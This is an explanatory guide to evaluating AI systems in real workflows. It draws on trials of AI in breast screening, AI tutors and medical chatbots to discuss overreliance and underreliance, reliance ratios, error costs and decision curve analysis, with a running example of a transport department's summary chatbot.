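In Sweden and the UK, two specialists normally read every screening mammogram. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, distinguish three ways to bring in AI. It can replace one of the two readers, in which case an evaluator needs to know whether a person and a program do as well as two people. It can advise the readers, for example by marking suspicious areas, in which case the evaluator should compare readers with and without the advice. Or it can sort scans by risk so people spend less time on the low-risk ones, where the main worry is what a single reader will miss.

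The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that in the trial's earlier results, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

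The final results came out in January 2026 and concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, but it did not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten.

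Sensitivity clearly improved, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The counts imply that radiologists found roughly 338 of 420 cancers at screening with AI and 262 of 355 without it. So the gain comes mostly from the about 76 extra cancers found at screening, and much less from the 11 fewer that appeared later. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

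MASAI therefore supports using AI to sort scans and advise radiologists together, with at least one radiologist reading every scan. Its results don't show how much each use contributed, so a hospital that wants only the marks or only the sorting would be extrapolating, as would one that installs a newer version of the software. MASAI used version 1.7, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. In a later comparison, that version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. With the newer version, the rule "two readers for a score of 10" would therefore select a different set of women.

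Unlike MASAI, Warren and colleagues tested replacing a reader outright, using past scans from 45,602 women at two London centres. They paired the first reader's original decision with the AI's, and had new pairs of readers arbitrate the cases that each centre's rules would send to arbitration. The result was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points. But arbitration removed much of what the AI might have added. Between them, the first reader and the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall after arbitration. The arbitrators sometimes had good reason to overrule the AI, which had failed to locate the tumour correctly in 36 of the 84 overruled cancer cases where experts had recorded its position.

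The Aberdeen study compared 17 workflows for one tool. As an extra check after two human readers, the tool raised the reading workload by 6% and the number of women recalled by 11.3%. When it replaced the second reader wherever it agreed with the first, one setting cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading had caught. However, only the extra check ran live. De Vries and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader, which assumes that people read scans the same way when they know the second reader is a program.

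Better evidence is coming from a trial in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years. The trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists three groups: AI as second reader, AI to sort scans, and two human readers as now. The researchers will compare each AI group with standard reading, so the trial should give a separate result for each use of AI.

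### Three AI tutors

Classroom trials raise the same issue, though the evidence is less clear-cut. Two randomised trials reported in 2026 and an experiment from 2025 fitted AI tutors into students' work in different ways and had very different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms, half of which used an AI tutor for eight weeks. The teacher ran each session, introducing the topic, setting pairs of students to work on it with the tutor, leading a discussion and summing up. Google paid an outside firm to write and run the tests. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and stronger students gained more. The size of the average gain is uncertain, though, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488.

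In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. They randomly chose grades in which students who were behind in maths would practise on Khan Academy, an online learning site with an AI tutor called Khanmigo. The tutor was available during practice, but students mostly had to ask for it. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without the tutor. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two thirds of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

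Students may also have a chatbot that will do the work for them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high school students with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance did not worsen exam results.

| Trial | Students | Place of the tutor | Outcome | Effect on scores |
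|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Grades 7 and 8, Sierra Leone | Lessons that teachers planned and led | Independent maths test | +0.258 standard deviations after eight weeks |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Grades 6 to 8, behind in maths, Tennessee | Optional help during supervised practice | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 standard deviations a year |
| Bastani and colleagues | High school students | Unrestricted GPT-4 during practice | Later exams without AI | Lower, but not with the restricted version |

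The contrast between the trials can't be put down to whether a teacher was in charge, because the tutor, the students, the outcome and the alternative also differed. Some of the Tennessee comparison classes, for example, were using other maths software. A fairer test would keep the tutor and the students the same and vary only how the students use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low mention a small experiment of this kind, in one class in the same district, which randomised both access to a tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

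### Where workflow maps go wrong

Evaluators often describe the official process instead of the real one. The Tennessee timetable provided a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, or 125 to 200 minutes a week, but schools shortened or cancelled sessions for assemblies, exams and staff absences. Even in the second year, when the programme ran better, its students did only a little over 45 extra minutes of Khan Academy practice a week. An evaluator working from the timetable would have attributed the result to several times as much practice as students did.

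Testing on tidy inputs is another common mistake, because it leaves out the cases that never reach the system. Of the 17,421 women who attended screening in Aberdeen during the study, 4,992 had scans that never reached the AI, because an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes without activity. The tool's own rules excluded another 1,260 examinations. The published gains apply to the women whose scans the AI read, and de Vries and colleagues note that the gains would look smaller across everyone who attended. The English trial avoids this problem by counting women with unreadable scans in the group they were assigned to. The department can do the same. If its chatbot fails to open 20 of 200 reports and handles 170 of the other 180 correctly, it scores 94% on the reports it read but 85% on all the reports it received.

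Finally, people leave out rework. When Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI, the number of readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The first centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, so every extra disagreement added work, while the second already sent every recall. Warren and colleagues put the overall saving in reading time at 40%. Rework can cancel a much larger share of the time saved. Suppose the chatbot saves an officer 30 minutes of drafting per summary, but a colleague spends 20 minutes checking each one and one in ten needs an hour's rewriting. The department then saves an average of four minutes per summary.

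## Establishing who relies on the output and how they check it

Spending twenty minutes checking each summary is worthwhile only if the colleague catches the overstatements, which depends on both the colleague and the chatbot. The task specification should therefore list everyone who will rely on the output and answer five questions about each of them.

1. What do they already know? In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, so the results of a test with traffic engineers may not hold for councillors.
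2. Can they see the source? A colleague with the report open can look for the engineers' caveats. A councillor who has only the web page can judge whether the sentence sounds plausible, and "cuts waiting times by 12%" does.
3. How long does a check take? Finding the evidence for one sentence in a 60-page report might take 20 minutes, or one minute if the chatbot gives a page number. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to automated advice more when it is harder to verify.
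4. Can they undo what they did? The department can correct its web page in minutes, but it can't easily reverse a funding vote that relied on the page. The specification should also estimate how long an error would go unnoticed.
5. Who else bears the consequences? People who live near the next hundred junctions will live with the software without having read the summary or the report. Somebody has to do the checking for them.

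Evaluators shouldn't assume that people check an output just because they could. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 said they had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, while 30 said they had followed it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so the lack of checking doesn't just mean that these people trusted chatbots more. But the group is small, and observing whether people check is safer than asking them.

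### Advice, drafts and unreviewed actions

The chatbot's sentence about traffic lights could be used in three ways. It is advice if an officer who has read the report treats it as a second opinion, a draft if the officer edits it for the web page, and an unreviewed action if publishing software posts it without anyone reading it.

| Output | What to measure | A test for the department |
|---|---|---|
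| Advice | People's decisions with and without it, separately for right and wrong advice | Officers judge what each trial showed, with the chatbot's summary for a random half of the reports |
| Draft | Errors left after editing, and total time including the editing | Graders compare the edited paragraphs with the reports |
| Unreviewed action | The system's own error rate on real cases, how serious the errors are, and how long they last | Graders examine a random sample of posted summaries |

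Evaluators should count omissions in drafts separately from false statements. An editor can spot a clumsy phrase by reading the draft, but has to know the report to notice that the school holidays are missing.

Unreviewed actions need the largest tests because nobody will catch the errors later. If graders find no errors in 200 posted summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 summaries without an error.

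The official label can be wrong. If officers approve each draft in five seconds, the department is in effect publishing unreviewed summaries. The share of drafts that officers leave unchanged doesn't show how carefully they review them, since a good draft needs no changes. A better test is to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the officers miss. If people will later have to work without the system, as school pupils do in exams, the evaluator should also test them without it.

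### A study of medical advice with 1,298 people

When the output is advice, a system's own score can be very different from the quality of its users' decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference in a randomised study for the journal *Nature Medicine*. (Andrew Bean also led the review of benchmarks described earlier.)

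Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student's sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o (OpenAI), Llama 3 (Meta), Command R+ (Cohere) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

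When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios and asked the questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. This was worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, although the abstract describes the chatbot users only as no better than the control group. On the course of action, chatbot users and the control group did about equally well, and participants chose correctly about 43% of the time. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that question, so there was much less room for accuracy to fall when people used them.

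The transcripts show where the 94.9% went.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because participants told them less. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out important information. Participants added further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models were also inconsistent, and Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that "very, very small words make very big differences." Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening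 bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The one who wrote that the headache came on suddenly got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

More information was lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, while participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

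Bean and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which a second model played the patient, a method developers often hope will find such problems at lower cost. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and they failed on different scenarios. A scenario's score with simulated patients was unrelated to its score with people for naming conditions, and only weakly related for choosing a course of action. The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

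Real participants, in different ways, left things out, asked narrow questions ("Could this be related to stress?") and ignored good suggestions. A model playing a patient probably describes the scenario more completely, and in much the same way each time, although the study did not isolate the cause. Exam questions were no better as a guide, since in several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about the same conditions while its users scored under 20%. The transport department would make a similar mistake if it asked a second chatbot to play the councillors.

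The study is limited because its participants were not ill and had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients lack. The scoring may also have widened the gap, because one relevant condition was enough for a point, and people who list only one or two conditions have few chances to name a relevant one. The models are also now more than two years old.

### Newer models and trained users

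Developers have since built systems that draw more information out of people, which should help with the first of the two losses. Doctors have good reason to take a careful history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the final one.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested this approach through an offer to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that guides people step by step through preparing for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better fitted to each patient, and about as safe. The agents' users also felt prepared more often. But people can feel prepared and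 still make the wrong decision, so the study doesn't show whether newer systems have closed the gap that Bean and colleagues found. Another Google chatbot took histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on the preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six of them, and there was no comparison group.

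Tests without human users give mixed results for newer models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which, for more than half of the emergency cases, the system advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going straight to hospital. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with both exam-style prompts and messages like those patients write, and attributes part of the failure to the exam format. A registered trial, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, should be more informative about decisions. It randomly assigns members of the public to use DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their answers with their initial unaided guesses.

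Clinicians know which symptoms to report and can judge the suggestions better, and in simulated cases they often benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% without. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. With an assistant based on GPT-4o, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% when they had no aids at all. (One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.)

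The Spanish study also measured overreliance on wrong advice against a baseline. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The first figure alone would overstate overreliance, because only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to the advice, and that difference was not statistically significant.

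Two other trials planted errors in the AI's recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked on six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Doctors offered only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those offered recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 with 72 doctors, again with errors in half the cases. Some doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.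 Neither trial had a group without AI, so they can't show whether doctors would have done better alone or whether the newer model changed how much doctors rely on it.

The evidence from real clinics is less encouraging. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics staffed by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. For about half of the officers, a model (GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public, 2026) checked their notes during the visit. The officers with AI wrote better notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) was too wide to distinguish a modest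 benefit from none.

This may be partly because the officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and they rated 91.8% of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 19.5% of them, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The experts thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

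A trial in Nigeria suggests caution about calling that underreliance. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics draft a care plan for each patient and then revise it after feedback from a model. A physician examined the same patient and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

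Abaluck and colleagues judged the model's recommendations against those physicians' own tests and prescriptions, and found that they were about as likely to make a plan worse as to make it better. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. They would have gained little by following more. If the Kenyan experts also judged the advice from written records, they may have overrated it, and some of the officers' refusals may have been sensible. For the same reason, the department's graders need to see the full report when they decide whether an officer was wrong to reject a summary.

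### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Overreliance means following wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Questionnaires about trust don't measure either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that trust is an attitude while reliance is behaviour, and that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a pair of ratios, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that separate the two failures. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. The ratios count only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, a person who already agrees with the AI gives no clear sign of relying on it.

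Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose an officer judges whether each of 200 summaries overstates its report, once before and once after seeing whether the department's program flagged the summary.

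| First answers | Cases | What the officer did next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | Kept the answer | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Kept the answer | 0 |
| Only the program right | 60 | Followed the program in 42 | 42 |
| Only the officer right | 40 | Kept her own answer in 22 | 22 |

Her relative AI reliance is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 22 ÷ 40, or 0.55. Alone, she would have been right in 130 cases (65%) and the program in 150 (75%). Together they are right in 154 (77%), two percentage points better than the program alone. If she had always chosen the right answer when either she or the program had it, they would have reached 95%.

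Now suppose she keeps her own verdict in only 10 of the 40 cases where she is right and the program is wrong. Her relative AI reliance is still 0.70, but her relative self-reliance falls to 0.25 and the pair's accuracy to 71%. The department would get better verdicts from the program alone. An evaluator who reported only how often people accept good advice would miss this.

The ratios leave out the 100 cases where the officer and the program agree, but agreement can affect checking too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. An officer who already believes in the traffic-light software may therefore accept "cuts waiting times by 12%" without checking it. The ratios also can only be calculated when there is a right answer, and advice on personal or moral questions may not have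 one.

The test conditions may also differ from real work. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these, 20 had people make decisions in steps, and 20 used novices. An experienced officer who sees the chatbot's draft before forming her own view may behave differently.

### The decision-theoretic criticism

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't distinguish following the AI too often overall from following it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. It also treats a mistake as equally bad whether the AI was slightly or much less likely than the person to be right.

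It can even give contradictory diagnoses. In the second version of the example, the officer wrongly followed the program 30 times and wrongly rejected it 18 times, which suggests that she relies on it too much. Yet the pair scored lower than the program alone, so she could have done better by following it every time.

Their alternative starts with the reliance level, which is how often the person goes with the AI when the two disagree. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker, who chooses between the two answers as well as the same information allows. To apply this to the officer, we need to know what clues she had. Suppose 60 of the 100 disagreements concerned clean text files, where the program was right 50 times, and 40 concerned scans, where it was right only 10 times. If the type of file is the only useful clue, the ideal decision-maker follows the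 program on clean files and the officer on scans. That gives 50 + 30 = 80 right answers, plus the 90 cases where both were right, for an accuracy of 85%.

The baseline is the officer or the program working alone, whichever does better. Here it is the program, at 75%. A good decision-maker can therefore add at most ten points, and the framework measures losses as shares of those ten points. Reliance loss is what even an ideal decision-maker would lose by following the program as often as the officer does. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following the program in the wrong cases.

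| | Officer keeps 22 of 40 | Officer keeps 10 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 60% | 72% |
| Best possible accuracy at that level | 85% | 82% |
| Actual accuracy | 77% | 71% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.3 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 1.1 |

In the first version, the officer follows the program exactly as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Training her to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help, but a note that it handles scans badly could help a great deal. In the second version, she follows it too often, but most of the loss still comes from choosing the wrong cases. Her losses add up to more than 1 because she and the program together do worse than the program alone.

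Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments and found losses that the original interpretations had left out. The framework can also weight some errors more heavily than others. However, the evaluator has to know how well each clue predicts who is right, and with only 100 disagreements and several clues, they would largely be guessing. The two ratios are easier to calculate and are enough to reveal a problem, but the decision-theoretic version is worth the extra effort when the department has to decide how to fix it.

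### How a more accurate system can let more errors through

The department may eventually replace its chatbot with a better one and keep the human check. The share of published summaries that contain an error is then

error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

If the old chatbot makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 summaries and the checker catches 80% of those, 10 are published with an error. If the new chatbot makes errors in only 20 but the checker, now used to good summaries, catches 20% of those, the number published with an error rises to 16. To keep it at 10, the checker would have to catch half of the new chatbot's faulty summaries.

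The medical trials described here don't establish that people check less as errors become rarer, though it is plausible. Sánchez describes the most relevant experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

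So errors can badly mislead even experts after a run of good suggestions. But every radiologist saw the same mix of right and wrong suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether a more accurate system would have misled them more. The trials with errors in half the cases don't help either, since nobody would deploy a system that bad and doctors may be more alert when errors are common. The fall from 80% to 20% in the example is an assumption the department would have to test.

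The head of communications could do that by planting overstatements among the summaries her colleague checks, and removing any he or she misses before publication. Twenty errors would be enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 20%. But if only 2% of summaries contain an error, the colleague would have to check a thousand summaries to see 20 errors, which would take 20 months at 50 summaries a month. Planting an error in every fifth summary would cut this to two months, but the colleague would learn to expect errors.

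## Setting the success criteria and the cost of each error

Planting errors would let the head of communications measure a catch rate, but she would still have to decide what rate is high enough. She should decide that before the test, along with what she means by a good summary and how much she minds each kind of mistake.

### From a wish to a criterion

Every success criterion must specify what will be observed and what level it must reach. To turn "The summaries should be accurate" into a criterion, she must add both, along with a baseline for comparison. The levels below are invented.

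| Wish | What to observe | Level | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Share of summaries with a claim stronger than the report's, according to graders who have read the report | At most 5 in 100 | Officers' own summaries of the same reports |
| Useful | Share of councillors who can say what a trial did and didn't show after reading only the summary | 10 percentage points above the baseline | Councillors who read the press release |
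| Quick | Officers' minutes per published summary, including checking and rewriting | 10 minutes below the baseline | The time officers take now |
| Dependable | Share of reports for which five requests produce five acceptable summaries | At least 90 in 100 | The chatbot the department already has |

The baseline should be what the department would do without the chatbot. A comparison with publishing no summary would make even a poor chatbot look useful.

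It also helps to try a criterion on an absurd output. A blank page passes the accuracy test in the table because it contains no claim stronger than the report's, so the department also needs a criterion for coverage, such as the share of the engineers' main findings and caveats that appear in the summary. The Australian government's rules for its agencies, in *Statement 12*, require several complementary metrics because a single one can create false confidence. They also advise agencies to check that the metrics are still right when the system has too little information, such as when the chatbot receives a scan it can't read.

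### Requirements and trade-offs

Some properties are required in every summary, however good the rest of it is. For example, if a trial report has an appendix that names people injured at a junction, the summary must leave those names out, because no amount of clarity or brevity would make up for publishing them. The department can weigh brevity against coverage, however, and might accept a longer summary if it included another caveat.

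Adding everything into one score hides the difference between requirements and other properties. If graders award ten points for each of ten properties, a summary that breaks a requirement by naming an injured cyclist can still score 90%. Graders should first fail any summary that breaks a requirement, then score only the remaining summaries.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the research behind Princeton University's comments to NIST. It leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well.

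Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a severe one counts 1. An agent that commits a severe violation, such as exposing a customer's data, in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation in four out of 100. Anyone who cares about the difference needs a separate limit on severe violations.

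Testing can't establish that something never happens, as the calculation for unreviewed summaries showed, so it is better to enforce a requirement where possible. For example, the department could delete the appendix before the chatbot receives the report, and then test the deletion.

### The cost of a false alarm and a miss

Many criteria involve two kinds of error. A program that flags suspect summaries can wrongly flag a sound one or miss an overstated one, and making it more sensitive usually increases false alarms. How sensitive it should be depends on how much harm each error does.

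Let *q* be the probability that a particular summary is overstated. If an officer checks it, there is a probability of 1 − *q* that she has wasted her time, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C(false alarm). If she doesn't check it, the expected cost is *q* × C(miss). Both costs are relative to the right choice for that summary. Checking is worthwhile when the second amount is larger, which happens when *q* is above the threshold

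*p* = C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, and the head of communications thinks an overstatement on the website does as much harm as losing 400 minutes of staff time. A false alarm wastes 20 minutes. A miss does a net 380 minutes of harm, because catching the overstatement would have taken 20 minutes. The threshold is therefore 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. If she put the harm at 100 minutes instead, the threshold would be 20%.

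People who find it hard to quantify harm can instead say how many cases they would check to find one real problem. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an officer who would check at most 20 summaries to find one overstatement has a threshold of 5%.

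The head of communications can use the same reasoning to set the highest error rate at which summaries can be published unchecked. If a checker caught every overstatement, checking all the summaries would be worthwhile whenever the chatbot's error rate was above 5%. If the checker catches only 80%, each check prevents less harm, and the limit rises to 20 ÷ (0.8 × 400), or 6.25%. The chatbot that overstates 10% of its reports exceeds both limits, so at these costs its summaries need checking.

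### Net benefit

The department might save time by checking only the summaries that a program flags. To compare programs, it can use a measure that Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis* for medical tests:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

TP is the number of true positives (here, overstated summaries that the program flags), FP is the number of false positives, or false alarms (sound summaries that it flags), and *n* is the number of summaries. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) equals C(false alarm) ÷ C(miss), so multiplying FP by it converts false alarms into the equivalent number of lost true positives. At a threshold of 5%, the fraction is 1/19, so 19 false alarms offset one true positive. At 20%, it is 1/4, so four false alarms do.

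Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are overstated. Program A flags 95 of them and raises 180 false alarms, while program B flags 80 and raises 30. The baselines are checking every summary and checking none.

| | Program A | Program B | Check everything | Check nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated summaries flagged | 95 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| False alarms | 180 | 30 | 900 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
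| Net benefit at *p* = 0.05 | 0.0855 | 0.0784 | 0.0526 | 0 |
| Net benefit at *p* = 0.20 | 0.0500 | 0.0725 | −0.1250 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, A is better. Its net benefit of 0.0855 is equivalent to catching 85.5 overstatements per 1,000 summaries with no false alarms. At 20%, B is better, and checking every summary is worse than checking none.

Accuracy would have misled the department because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. It ranks A below a program that never flags anything, even though A is the best option at a threshold of 5%.

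Net benefit also depends on how common overstated summaries are. If only 10 of the 1,000 summaries were overstated and the programs' error rates stayed the same, A would flag 9.5 of them on average and raise 198 false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit would be about −0.001, slightly worse than checking nothing, while B's would be 0.006. A department that improves its chatbot may therefore need a different program to check it.

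The department must decide how sure it should be that A is better before choosing it. Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance matters little when somebody has to choose anyway. A person hurrying home should take the bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over the one that has averaged 35, even if the difference could be due to chance. An earlier paper, *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008), accepts that doctors may reasonably want more certainty before they abandon an accepted practice. The department could choose between two programs without requiring statistical significance if it can swap them next month, but require more certainty before ending human checks altogether.

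### Who sets the costs

Engineers can measure how many overstatements a program misses, but they have no special knowledge of how bad a miss is. The person who will make the decision should set the criteria after hearing from the people the errors affect, because the decision-maker often isn't one of them. False alarms take up officers' time, while misses mislead councillors and the residents who live with their votes. The head of communications may be affected by neither, so she shouldn't rely on her own sense of how bad each error is.

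Suppose the officers want a threshold of 20%, the head of communications favours 5% and a residents' group says 2%. They don't need to agree on a number to choose a program. Program A catches 15 more overstatements than B and raises 150 more false alarms, so A is better if one more catch is worth more than ten more false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold below about 9%. The residents and the head of communications should therefore both choose A, and only the officers should choose B. They still disagree about whether one catch is worth ten wasted checks, or 200 minutes, and the officers' objection might disappear if the department gave them the time.

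Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect whether a model is worth using. In a 2008 paper, Vickers and colleagues analysed 740 men who had a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer, of whom 192 had the disease. They guessed that most men's thresholds for having a biopsy would lie between 10% and 40%. Throughout that range, using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone or no one. A man who dreads cancer and a man who dreads biopsies could therefore both support using the model, each with his own threshold.

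This method assumes that one threshold applies to every case in the calculation, so if an overstatement about pedestrian safety is far worse than one about waiting times, the department should analyse the two kinds of report separately. It also assumes that enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh any harm. But people who object that a system discriminates against them are usually asking for a requirement that the system must meet, however good its average results are for everyone else.

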